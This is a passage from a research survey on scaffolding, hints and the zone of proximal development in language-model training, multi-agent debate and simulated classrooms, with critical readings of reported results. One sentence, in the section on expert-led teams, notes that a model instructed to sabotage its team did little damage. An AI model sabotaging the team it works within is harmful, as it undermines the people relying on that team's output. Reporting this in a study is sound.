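Each search starts from the most abstract hint, so a model that has improved gets less help. This resembles the contingent shift rule and CoMeT's return to the bottom rung. The table shows average scores on seven maths tests, taken without hints, for a model with 7 billion weights.

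| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9 |
| Only the most concrete kind of hint | 48.4 |
| Each kind of hint given all at once | 47.7 |
| Hints from the start of training | About 46 |
| No hints | 45.2 |

Going straight to the concrete hint gained 3.2 points, and grading the help gained another 2.5. Starting the help too early removed most of the benefit. These differences are less reliable than they look, because the average weights every test equally and some tests are very small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model solved 13 with the full method and 9 with ordinary training, and those four extra problems account for a third of the average gain.

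Zhang, Wu and colleagues also counted the problems that the model first solved with a hint and later solved alone, which is good evidence of transfer of responsibility. There were 483 in the first 300 steps. In ordinary training, 434 problems went from complete failure to success over the same period, so much of this progress would probably have happened without hints. The gap was much wider for a smaller model, with 2,670 problems in training with hints and 1,123 without.

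*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses part of the solution as the hint. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each half right one time in 100. It then solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. With the first half in the prompt, it succeeds once in 100.

In one study, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on problems it almost never solved. It saw the first 50% of each solution for 100 steps, then the first 25% for another 1,900. Its average on five maths tests without hints rose from 53.1 to 63.3. Another copy, trained for the same number of steps but shown 50% throughout, reached 60.3, so fading the hints added three points. A final stage with no hints added nothing.

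Most of the ten-point rise probably came from the training, not the hints. The AutoScaffold paper, described below, reprints a later table of the QuestA team's results in which the same starting model scores 60.4 after 2,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. If the figures are comparable, constant hints gave no benefit, and only fading hints did better than training without hints. The hints faded on a fixed schedule, so the fading was not contingent on what the model could do.

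### How AutoScaffold works

In these methods, people decide in advance what form the help takes and when it changes. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves both decisions to a teacher model. The teacher is GPT-5.5, whose weights stay fixed, and the students are much smaller open models. The teacher writes strategies for whole classes of tasks and hints for single tasks that the student keeps failing.

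The teacher updates the help after every ten training steps:

1. The program tests the student on tasks held out from training, with and without the current strategies.
2. The teacher looks through the student's recent rollouts. It can ask for success rates, read individual attempts, compare all the attempts at one task, or look up its own last three decisions.
3. It writes a diagnosis and proposes new strategies and hints. It also sets how often the student sees each strategy, up to half the time.
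4. The program tests each new strategy on the held-out tasks.
5. The teacher adopts the new strategy, keeps the old one, combines them, or removes both.

The teacher is instructed to focus on tasks where every rollout fails and to start withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than half the time without it.

One of the test domains is ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues publish the full record of an update at step 30 of one run. In the failed attempts the teacher read, the student tried to heat objects with the coffee machine and the stove but never went to the microwave, the only appliance that works. When it had to examine something under a lamp, it kept typing a command that the game rejects and never switched the lamp on. When it had to put two objects in one place, it put the first one down and picked it up again. The teacher wrote a strategy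 for each problem, and the program tested the strategies on 30 held-out games per class. The table converts the published percentages into games won.

| Task | No strategy | Current strategy | New strategy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an object | 2 | 9 | 12 | Adopted |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 8 | 9 | 9 | Adopted |
| Put two objects in one place | 4 | None yet | 3 | Dropped |

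The teacher dropped the last strategy over a difference of one game, which is well within chance. It may have thrown away good advice.

At the next update, the student's success without any strategy had risen from 6.2% to 16.7% on heating and from 19.6% to 34.7% on the lamp tasks. It also rose from 21.6% to 47.4% on cleaning, where the strategy had not changed, so ordinary practice explains part of the improvement. The teacher removed the lamp strategy three updates later and the heating strategy four updates later, when they had stopped helping.

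### Results without the scaffolds

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the students in four domains with all help removed. The kernels in the last row are small programs that run on graphics chips. The score is the share of tasks the student got right within three tries, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

| Domain | Student | Ordinary reinforcement learning | AutoScaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 93.9% |
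| Answering questions with a search tool | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-4B | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Competition maths | Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Writing GPU kernels | Qwen3-8B | 47% | 50% |

The search result is the best evidence that students learned something general. They trained on two sets of questions and gained about as much on five other sets (4.1 points) as on those two (3.8 points).

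The maths gains are small, and the self-hinting method from February 2026 did about as well. It draws hints from the correct solution, and a fixed rule sets their strength according to how often all the attempts in a group get the same result. On Qwen3-4B it reached 70.0%, against 70.1% for AutoScaffold. Scaf-GRPO reached 68.5%, slightly below ordinary training, so its earlier advantage did not carry over to this newer student. A stronger student may have fewer problems on which every attempt fails, leaving less room for hints to help.

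The figures for ordinary training also come mostly from other groups' papers, so a difference of a point or two could be due to other details of the set-up. The seven-point difference on household tasks is harder to explain that way. AutoScaffold's main attraction is that one procedure worked in four quite different domains, with teacher-model fees of a few dollars per run.

### When help was worse than no help

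Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method on the household tasks:

| Version | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Full AutoScaffold | 93.9% |
| Teacher updates every 20 steps | 90.4% |
| Teacher updates every 5 steps | 90.1% |
| Ordinary training, no help | 86.7% |
| Student sees the strategies on every task | 86.0% |
| Teacher sees only a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
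| No tests on held-out tasks | 79.8% |
| Fixed set of strategies from another project | 78.6% |

Four of these versions did worse than no help. The crude tests on 30 games matter a great deal, presumably because a bad strategy applies to a whole class of tasks for ten steps before it can be changed.

The fixed set of strategies did worst, eight points below no help. This comparison cannot establish that help has to adapt, because the strategies came from Skill0, a project that trained a larger model, and may have been wrong for this student. A cleaner experiment took the same half-trained student at several points between steps 20 and 80 and trained three copies for another 20 steps each. The copy with the teacher's newly revised strategies did better every time than the copy with the previous strategies, and better than the copy with none. This is direct evidence for revising help, at least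 over short periods.

Showing the strategies on every task removed the whole benefit. The formula for mixed groups would not predict this, since it implies that a strategy that makes more groups mixed should always be shown. The student probably came to depend on the strategies because it never practised without them. But QuestA showed its model at least a quarter of every solution throughout training, and the model still improved without hints. Perhaps half a maths solution leaves a model more to work out than instructions for heating a mug do.

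### The contingent shift rule in numbers

For Nemotron-1.5B, the maths hints were opening parts of the correct solution, as in QuestA, but the teacher could change the share for groups of problems according to how the student had done. At step 100, of the 2,560 problems in the latest block, the student had failed all eight attempts on 575, succeeded on all eight on 156, and had mixed results on the rest. The teacher made these changes, with a limit of 50%:

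| Result of the eight attempts | Share of the solution shown before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | Up to 25% | 20 points more |
| All failed | 26% to 49% | 10 points more |
| Mixed, with more than half right | Above 0% | 5 points less |
| All succeeded | Above 0% | 10 points less |

This applies the contingent shift rule to thousands of problems. The teacher's instructions specified which way to adjust the help, but the teacher chose the amounts. It also checked the results. When 117 problems that it had moved from 25% to 50% came up again, the student succeeded at least once on 86 of them.

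The student reached 62.4% on the maths tests after 350 steps, compared with 61.1% after 1,100 steps on QuestA's timetable. This suggests that contingent help saves training time, but the teacher also added short notes about common mistakes, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Help did not fade much overall. The average share of the solution shown to the student rose from 28.7% to 33.7% in the first 100 steps, then fell to 26.7% by the end of training.

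### Setting harder tasks instead of giving help

Another way to get mixed groups is to change the tasks. Yu, Lee and Feng (2026), in *STRETCH the Boundaries*, had one model set its own tasks and solve them, with a different prompt for each role. They call the task-setting role the Scaffolder. The two roles take turns:

1. The model writes eight versions of a task.
2. A frozen copy of the model attempts each version eight times.
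3. Each version earns the score that *ZPD Detector* gives to training questions, p × (1 − p), raised to a power that controls how sharply the reward peaks. Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Training makes high-scoring versions more likely.
4. A frozen copy of the task-setter then writes a task, the model attempts it eight times, and GRPO updates the model in the usual way.

The reward is highest for a task that the model solves half the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. At the end of each pass, the model also trains on its own successful tasks and solutions so its output stays well formed.

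Yu and colleagues tried this on planning problems, where the model writes code to divide up limited resources, and on haggling over second-hand goods. Qwen2.5-7B solved 31.6% of one set of planning problems before training and 63.6% afterwards, slightly more than the roughly 62% reached by the best competing methods. In haggling, the share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 33% to 79%, compared with 72% for the next best method. But GPT-4o-mini both played the seller and helped judge the results, and the researchers acknowledge that the trained model may partly have learned to suit that seller.

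They also varied the success rate that the task-setter aims for. The model solved 63.6% of the planning problems with a target of 50%, 56.7% with a target of 80%, and 50.5% with a target of 20%. The formula for mixed groups gives 20% and 80% the same value, so it can't explain why tasks that were too hard lowered the score more than tasks that were too easy. The extra training on successful solutions might explain the difference, since hard tasks produce fewer of them. Removing that training lowered the score to 44.7%, below the scores for the 20% and 80% targets.

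Despite its name, STRETCH doesn't scaffold the solver. The solver gets no hint, plan or partial solution, so there is no support to withdraw. Adjusting difficulty, as the Taipei programming course did, keeps learners on tasks they can sometimes do alone, whereas scaffolding helps them with tasks they can't. Both can work, but evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does. QuestA falls between the two, because giving the student half a solution makes the problem easier, but the problem itself stays the same and the student eventually has to solve all of it.

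### A "ZPD threshold" for distillation

Distillation means training a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher" model. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organises this like a school course. Their program finds topics on which the student falls well behind the teacher, orders them so that prerequisites come first, and has the teacher write simplified lessons. The student moves to the next stage when it reaches at least 90% of the teacher's score on every topic. Until then, it gets extra lessons on the same stage.

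They also limit how much the difficulty can increase between stages, and call the limit a ZPD threshold, after the zone of proximal development. The rule is

next stage's average score − this stage's average score ≤ 0.15 × this stage's average score,

where the scores are the student's own. If the student scores 40% on this stage, the next one can have a score of at most 46%. But a high score means an easy stage. As printed, the rule stops the next stage from being much easier and lets through a stage on which the student scores 5%. The software may calculate it differently. In either case the rule uses only what the student can do alone, so it doesn't measure a zone in the sense of the previous section.

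With OpenAI's o1 as the teacher, a student model with 3 billion weights solved 55.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 52.0% for the best rival method. Putting the topics in random order cut this to 51.7%, so the ordering accounts for the whole advantage in maths. The order made almost no difference to writing code (40.6% against 40.2%), where simplifying the lessons mattered more. He, Chen and colleagues did not test removing only the threshold. They tried different values and report that 0.15 worked best, but it is unclear what that shows if the rule runs backwards.

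The choice of example problems mattered far more than any of the teaching methods. The teacher model builds its lessons from 3,000 of these problems, and taking them from a better collection raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 6.3% to 27.5%.

### An "adaptive" teacher that did not look at the student

Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, worked with a tiny model trained on only 100 million words, an amount meant to be plausible for a child. Such models write mostly grammatical sentences but are very poor at conversation. When one was asked what it liked to do in summer, its reply began "What's the matter?" and continued with complaints about being angry.

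In one experiment, a small model continued a conversation, a larger model wrote a better reply, and training pushed the small model towards that reply. The small model's average score on a set of language tests rose from 28.5 to 30.9. Its replies became somewhat more coherent, but human judges still found most of its conversations inappropriate and incoherent.

In another experiment, the teacher adapted its language to a learner by moving up the European scale for foreign-language learners over five rounds, from elementary (A2) to near-native (C2). A second version went from the hardest level to the easiest. After the fifth round both versions averaged 30.7, about the same as the model from the first experiment. The rising order scored better on measures of conversational coherence after the last round, but the two versions were almost equal one round earlier.

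So adapting the language added no clear benefit beyond that of the demonstrations. The two experiments used different teacher models, and Salhan and colleagues suggest that choosing from only five candidate replies per turn may have weakened the adaptive one. More importantly, this teacher followed a fixed syllabus and never checked what the student could do, so the experiment did not test contingent help.

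## How do language-model agents support one another at work and in simulated classrooms?

The training methods in the previous section change the student model's weights, so their effect can last after the help ends. When agents work together in ordinary use, their weights stay fixed, and one agent can help another only by adding to its prompt. This resembles the worked examples that Cui and Sachan gave to language models, except that the helper can observe the weaker agent's work and decide whether to step in.

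### Two meanings of "scaffold"

Engineers also use the word "scaffold", or "harness", for the permanent software that turns a language model into an agent. This software assembles the model's prompt, runs the tools it requests, stores its notes and decides when it should stop. Nobody plans to remove it, since there is no agent without it. Agent K had both kinds of scaffold, since its stages ended but the software that ran its code stayed throughout.

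Of the two kinds of scaffold, temporary help has worked if the learner does better after it is removed, and a harness has worked if the system does better with it in place.

*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, studied permanent scaffolds in Collab-Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the agents fetch, cut, cook and plate ingredients, then deliver the dish, and only one agent can use a station at a time. Each agent can also send its partner messages and ask it to do things.

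When the prompt explained clearly how to collaborate, larger models cooperated better than smaller ones, both with copies of themselves and with other models. Without that explanation, the models struggled to work out how to collaborate, and cooperation no longer improved regularly with size. So the larger models needed the instructions for their greater ability to help the team.

This makes benchmarks of cooperation hard to interpret, because a score partly reflects the designers' instructions. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents as teammates, argues that most work on multi-agent systems avoids the problem of cooperation by adding scaffolds or strict workflows. That criticism is fair if the goal is to learn whether a model could work with an unfamiliar partner, but it matters less if the goal is only to complete the task. *Theory of Scene* used an easier kitchen, where both agents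 had the full recipe and could reach every station, and removed the requests to a partner. Every method then delivered the dish in almost every game, so the researchers had to count dishes to tell the methods apart.

### Choosing which questions to explain

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), each explanation a teacher model gives another model uses resources, so the teacher has a budget, which is the share of questions it may explain. The models are very old now, but the method still clearly shows the choices involved in this kind of help.

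In the main experiment, the student was Flan-T5-Large, with 780 million weights, and the teacher was the larger Flan-T5-XL. The student answered yes-or-no questions that required background facts. Working alone, it wrote an explanation and then answered. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's, and the student only had to answer.

When a larger model explained randomly chosen questions to a smaller one, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 58% to at most 63%. Guessing would give about 50%. The larger model became steadily less accurate as it used more of the smaller model's explanations.

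The teacher did better when it chose the questions. It saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help, and then predicted both results for each new question:

expected utility = predicted chance of a correct answer with help − predicted chance without help.

Suppose the teacher can explain only one of these three invented questions.

| Question | Chance without help | Chance with help | Expected utility |
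|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| B | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
| C | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The teacher should explain B. A teacher that always helped where the student was weakest would choose C and waste the explanation. In Cui and Sachan's terms, B is probably in the student's zone of proximal development, so estimating expected utility amounts to predicting what falls in that zone before giving any help.

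With this rule, accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions. It fell back to 63% when the teacher explained all of them, because the teacher's explanations were sometimes wrong and replaced sound ones.

These figures overstate how much the teacher can help, because it had the correct answers when it calculated the utilities and could avoid questions where its explanation would mislead the student. When it had to rely on its own answers, the gain from explaining 20% of the questions fell from as much as 7 points to about 2. LLaMA-65B, a much stronger teacher, raised LLaMA-7B's score by up to 5 points without having the correct answers.

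Changing what the teacher said made less difference. Saha and colleagues showed the teacher human explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes, so that it would write similar ones. This raised the peak by less than two points. With the LLaMA models the gain was 2.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.09). Asher and colleagues found that personalized explanations did no better than generic ones for people, either.

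The last experiment tested new questions that the teacher did not explain. Over five rounds, the teacher added ten explained examples to LLaMA-7B's prompt, and the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. With unexplained examples, it rose to 59%. The explanations were still in the prompt during the test, so this apparent learning does not show how the model performs unassisted.

### SMART replaces single steps

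A helper can also step in partway through a problem. In SMART, short for "Small Reasons, Large Hints", a small model solves maths problems and a larger one rewrites the steps that look wrong. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Reasoning in Small Language Models with LLM Assistance*, drew the idea from research on scaffolding. It works like this:

1. The small model writes the next step of its solution.
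2. A program scores the step from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is below a threshold, usually about 0.9, the large model writes a replacement.
4. The small model continues from whichever step now stands.

Take a shop that cuts a price by 20% and then by another 10%. The small model might write that 80% of the price is left after the first cut, and score 0.96. It then writes that the second cut leaves 70%, and scores 0.41. The large model replaces this with a step saying that the second cut takes a tenth of the 80%, which leaves 72%. The small model concludes that the total discount is 28%. (The problem and scores are invented.)

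The help is contingent because it depends on the step the small model has just written. The large model intervened in a minority of solutions, and more on harder problems. It most often replaced the first step, where a mistake can carry through the rest of the solution.

SMART offers only one kind of help, which it calls a hint, but the large model does the whole step itself, like a tutor who joins the blocks for the learner. The large model receives only the question and the accepted steps, not the step it is replacing, so it can avoid the mistake but can't respond to it.

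Kim and colleagues tested SMART on 500 competition problems, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights helped by one with 7 billion, and a similar pair of Llama models. They tried two ways of searching for an answer:

- Best-of-N: the small model writes up to 16 complete solutions, with corrections, and the program picks the answer with the highest total score.
- Beam search: the program keeps only the most promising partial solutions after each step.

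With best-of-N, the Qwen pair was about 99% as accurate as the large model at every level of difficulty. Help raised the small model's accuracy by about 5% on the easiest problems and 73% on the hardest, relative to its original level. However, the large model had to write about as much text as it would have working alone. Beam search cut that text by up to 90% but was less accurate, reaching only 87% of the large model's accuracy at the second-hardest level. The two headline results, near-equal accuracy and a 90% saving, therefore come mostly from different set-ups.

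The scoring also takes compute, because the better method used a separate model with 8 billion weights, at least as large as the helper, to judge every step. The other method needed less compute because it used the small model's own confidence, but that confidence can be high even when the model is wrong.

Kim and colleagues suggest using SMART to run the small model on a phone and call the large one over the internet when necessary. This is a sensible use, though it does not train the small model.

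### Teams of stronger and weaker models

Many multi-agent systems don't assign a helper in advance. In a method called debate, several agents answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The system takes the majority answer as final. If debate worked like help from a more capable peer, the weaker agents would improve and the stronger ones would not get worse.

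Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debate in teams of three older models. The table compares each team's majority answer before and after two rounds of debate. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral is the weaker Mistral-7B.

| Team | Common-sense questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Mistral, no debate | 41.6% | 34.0% | 34.2% |
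| One Llama, no debate | 57.0% | 55.6% | 76.4% |
| Three Llamas | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llamas and one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

After debating with a Mistral, two Llamas did worse on all three tests than one Llama working alone. Models often gave up a right answer after reading a wrong argument for another one. The Mistral caused only part of the loss, since three Llamas debating among themselves also lost about four points, roughly half the loss with the Mistral.

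Debate sometimes raised a team's score. One GPT-4o-mini working with two Llamas went from 88.4% to 92.8% on school maths. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.2% alone, so the weaker models had caught up with it, but the team did no better.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, worked out how much weaker models gain from a stronger one. Their teams had two copies of one model and a single partner, and they compared each with three copies of the first model debating. Their rule is roughly

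gain = gap × uptake.

The gap is how much more accurate the partner is when it works with copies of itself, or zero if the partner is weaker. Uptake is how often a model that starts with a wrong answer switches to a right one when its partner started with a right one. The rule was fitted to nine pairings and then tested on Qwen-7B with two new partners. The prediction for each new partner used the uptake measured with the other.

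| Partner | Gap | Uptake | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1 points | 62% | 6.6 points | 7.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 points | 60% | 15.1 points | 16.9 points |

The rule is partly arithmetic, as Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge. If the partner can solve nearly everything that Qwen can, the gap is the share of questions that only the partner gets right, and multiplying it by uptake gives the share of answers corrected. The predictions for the new partners are better evidence, and they suggest that Qwen's uptake did not depend much on which model was helping.

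When the partner was weaker, the average gain was about half a point. In one test with multi-step questions, a weaker Qwen model joined two Gemma models. They adopted its right answers 62.5% of the time, but its wrong answers also misled them, and the net gain was only 1.2 points.

This seems to conflict with the losses Wynn and colleagues found, but the comparisons differ. Nilayam and colleagues subtracted the effect of a model debating with copies of itself, and their weaker partners were at most 11 points behind, whereas Mistral was more than 40 points behind Llama on school maths. A slightly weaker partner may do little harm in one exchange, even though a much weaker one can do a lot.

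Five rounds of debate with a stronger partner also used between 41 and 87 times as much text as asking that partner once. Even the best round beat the partner's single answer in only three of nine pairings. When the stronger model is available, it is usually better to ask it directly.

### Why a team doesn't follow its expert

Knowing whom to believe should help weaker agents, so in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) told them. Teams of four models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. Some tests came from research on human teams, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, with one agent given the experts' reasoning. Others were hard benchmarks that teams of different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, took together.

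On the benchmarks, teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. These are relative figures, so if the best member solves 80 problems and the team solves 60, the gap is 25%. To find the cause, Pappu and colleagues compared a team that didn't know who the expert was, a team that did, and the expert alone. Naming the expert closed only a little of the gap, so the main problem was using the expert's knowledge rather than identifying the expert.

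Judging from the conversations, this seems to be because the other agents tended to look for a compromise. For example, if the expert ranked an item first and everyone else ranked it ninth, the team might settle on fifth. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams did worse than small ones. But because the agents compromised, a single agent instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

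Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human teams reliably matched their expert once they knew who it was, but they did not run human teams themselves, so the size of the difference between human and model teams is uncertain. The result still shows that a more capable peer does not automatically provide the direction a tutor does. A tutor with a three-year-old is in charge of the lesson, while the expert in these teams has one vote in four.

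Agents can do better without talking to each other. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested mixed teams of small models and found that voting on separate answers beat debate by about one point in teams of three and two points in pairs. Giving better models more weight in the vote widened the lead. Accuracy depended on the members' overall ability, not on how different they were. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) similarly found that teams mixing models of about the same size seldom beat a team made up only of the best one.

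Teams of agents become less useful as the models improve. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* compared 260 set-ups with the same tools and computing budget. How well one agent did alone best predicted whether more agents would help, and above a certain score they were unlikely to help. That threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of new tests on two benchmarks of practical computer work. Because the budgets were equal, the study provides little evidence about large teams that divide up a job too big for one agent, or that have more computing power.

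### Classrooms made of agents

Some researchers simulate a classroom with agents playing both the teacher and the pupils, and deliberately make the pupil agents weaker. They do this to test teaching methods before using them on children. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, several models help one real person.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSchool*, built one of the more elaborate versions. The simplest way to simulate a pupil is to prompt a model with a description, such as "you are weak at geography". AgentSchool instead keeps a record of each pupil, with these main parts:

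- memories of earlier conversations;
- a map of concepts, each with a mastery score from 0 to 1;
- ways of thinking the pupil can use, such as comparing or explaining causes;
- misconceptions, each stored with the correct idea and a number for how stubborn it is.

A pupil might, for instance, have a mastery of 0.4 for climate and a stubborn belief that all deserts are hot. The mastery score changes as the lesson goes on:

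new mastery = old mastery + (quality of teaching × uptake) + support − forgetting,

with a weight on each part that varies between pupils, and the result kept between 0 and 1. One part of this formula should worry anyone who wants to study scaffolding. Support from a teacher or classmate adds to mastery directly. A simulated teacher who helps more therefore teaches more by definition, unless something else in the simulation counts against it, and the danger of helping too much disappears.

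The teacher works in a cycle of four steps. It plans the lesson, teaches it with support, tries different combinations of methods and kinds of help, and then records what seemed to work for next time. Ye and colleagues also define a score for how well a task fits a pupil's zone of proximal development:

fit = exp(−(difficulty − (mastery + d))² / 2s²).

Here d is how much further the pupil can get with help, and s is how much the difficulty can vary before the fit becomes poor. If mastery is 0.4, d is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a task of difficulty 0.6 gets the maximum score of 1, while tasks of difficulty 0.4 and 0.8 both score 0.14.

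This is closer to Vygotsky than scores that use only a learner's chance of success, because it distinguishes between his two ten-year-olds, who would have the same mastery and different values of d. But the designers supply d, whereas Vygotsky's examiner had to find it by helping the child.

### The lesson study

Ye and colleagues simulated a geography lesson with pupils from either AgentSchool or an earlier role-play simulator. The teacher was AgentSchool's adaptive one, the earlier simulator's, or one that followed a fixed script. They ran all six pairings of pupils and teacher on five language models. The table shows the average mastery of AgentSchool's pupils.

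| Language model | Adaptive teacher | Earlier teacher | Scripted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | **0.37** |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | **0.33** | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | **0.29** | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | **0.27** | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.24 | **0.26** |

The adaptive teacher led on two of the five models, but across all five the three teachers averaged almost the same, at 0.27, 0.27 and 0.28. With the earlier simulator's pupils, the adaptive teacher never came first outright. Ye and colleagues accept that the results do not show a general advantage, and suggest that adapting helps only when the pupils reveal enough about what they know. That is possible, but chance could explain many of the differences, which are small and based on only one figure for each combination. Ye and colleagues also did not record how well the teacher's tasks fitted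 the pupils' zones, which would have shown whether it was adapting as intended.

The pupils differed more clearly. AgentSchool's pupils had higher mastery in every matching comparison. Their misconceptions ranged from 0 with one model to 44 with another, while the earlier pupils had exactly two in all 15 cases. Varied misconceptions are more useful to a teacher than the same two every time, but they may not be the ones real children have, and the wide range suggests that they depend heavily on the model. The mastery scores also came from an analysis of the lesson's dialogue, not from a test after the teacher had gone.

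### Trying out a discussion scaffold on agents

*A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds* (Wu, Zhang and Lu, 2026) used agents to compare two ways of running a group discussion. GPT-4o played a teacher and five students, who discussed ten pieces of classical Chinese poetry. Each student had a role, such as leading, supporting or disagreeing.

The students simply replied under "Direct Speak", but under "Deep Think before Speak" they first had to interpret the poem, work out what the teacher wanted, consider what the others had said, and look for a new point or question. The table shows the average number of student contributions of each kind per discussion.

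| Kind of contribution | Direct Speak | Deep Think before Speak |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier point | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Brings in a new idea or angle | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Sets out the speaker's own view | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| Disagrees with someone | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Answers someone's question | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The teacher also gave less guidance and more encouragement in the discussions with the thinking step. Theories of learning predict that thinking first leads to deeper discussion, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the simulation reproduces real group learning.

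That conclusion is too strong. The prompt told the agents to look for something new to say, so the increase in new things they said mainly shows that GPT-4o follows instructions. The researchers also assumed that every student would use the scaffold exactly as intended, but real students often don't. Most students with Khanmigo hardly wrote to it, and a teenager asked to think through four questions before speaking may well skip them. No one measured what the agents learned about the poems, so at best the study shows a change in how they talked.

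### What simulated students can show about real ones

Agreement with a theory is weak evidence here because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about education. A model asked to play a pupil may produce what textbooks say pupils do. For example, Ye and colleagues' simulated break times produced isolated aggressive pupils, cliques and popular children at the centre of the group. These patterns are plausible, but a model could have learned them from books about school.

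Simulated students are more useful for finding a tutor's faults than for showing that it works. If a tutor gives the answer away to an agent that asks for it three times, it will probably do the same for a child. A designer can run thousands of such conversations overnight without harming anyone. But a scaffold that works on obedient agents may fail with children who are bored, shy or in a hurry.

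To learn more than that, researchers need to compare the simulation with real results on the point they care about, as Ye and colleagues themselves argue. The simulation needs realistic turn-taking to support claims about discussion, and realistic errors and progress to support claims about learning. Ye and colleagues describe their own results as checks within the simulator that can suggest hypotheses to test in schools.

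One such comparison would simulate a trial whose result is known. Simulated students could practise maths with an unrestricted chatbot and then take an exam without it, as the students in Turkey did. If they didn't do worse in the exam, the simulation would be missing the main danger of too much help. The trial would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the data might include its result.

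### Which of these designs scaffold?

None of these designs withdraws help as the helped agent improves. In most of them, doing so would have little point, since the agent keeps what it was shown only as text. The last column covers unassisted performance, which none of the studies measured after a period of help.

| Design | Is the help contingent? | Does it fade? | Does the helped agent do better alone afterwards? |
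|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for cooperating in the cooking game | No, they are part of the prompt | No | Not tested; models without them struggled |
| Saha and colleagues' teacher | Yes, in choosing which questions to explain | No | Not tested; gains on new questions came with explanations still in the prompt |
| SMART | Yes, it depends on the score of each step | No | Not tested; the small model itself does not change |
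| Debate in mixed teams | No, every agent sees the others' answers | No | Not tested |
| AgentSchool's teacher | By design, but the study did not check | Not measured | Not tested; mastery came from the lesson's dialogue |
| "Deep Think before Speak" | No, the same steps come before every contribution | No | Not tested |

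## Where does the comparison between a child and a language model fail?

Researchers who apply Vygotsky's terms to language models only need a model to resemble a child in the ways that make a method work, and they rarely claim a broader resemblance. Where the two differ in those ways, the method needs some other justification.

### What stays after the help stops

Internalisation is the process by which something people do together becomes part of how one of them thinks. Vygotsky (1978), in *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, a chapter of *Mind in Society*, explained it with the example of pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and the mother sees what the baby wants and comes to help. The failed grab has worked as a message, although the baby did not mean it as one. Later the child makes the movement on purpose to get the mother's attention, and it shrinks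 into a pointing gesture. Kovač and colleagues give the example of counting, which children first do aloud with an adult and later do in their heads.

An agent that gets a hint in its prompt goes through nothing like this. When the conversation ends, the hint is gone.

One reply is that agents can store notes. Vygotsky accepted memory outside the head. He wrote that for many functions "the stage of external signs lasts forever", and he counted tying a knot as a reminder among the higher forms of behaviour. But he thought it mattered that the person who remembers also tied the knot. Many agents don't meet this condition, because ordinary software decides what to save and pastes it into every prompt. An agent that chooses what to write down, and looks it up when a new task calls for it, comes closer. A researcher could tell an agent to take notes for a while, then drop the instruction and see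 whether it still takes them.

Training is a better reply because it changes the weights. AutoScaffold tests its students with all help removed, but Zhang and colleagues point out that some similar methods, such as SkillRL and SLIM, leave written skills in the prompt during the final test. Scores from those methods can't show how much the student has learned to do without the written skills. Even a test without help shows only that a gain has lasted. A student that now heats mugs correctly may have had more successful attempts to learn from. To show internalisation, researchers would need evidence that the student produces the teacher's help for itself, for example by writing out the same check before it acts.

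Musat, Tolins and colleagues at Google DeepMind go much further in *Position* (2026), arguing that good reasoning is itself internalised "social friction", the effort of settling disagreements with others. They say this claim would be wrong if agents trained on solitary reasoning did just as well on unfamiliar kinds of problem as agents trained on records of several agents resolving a dispute.

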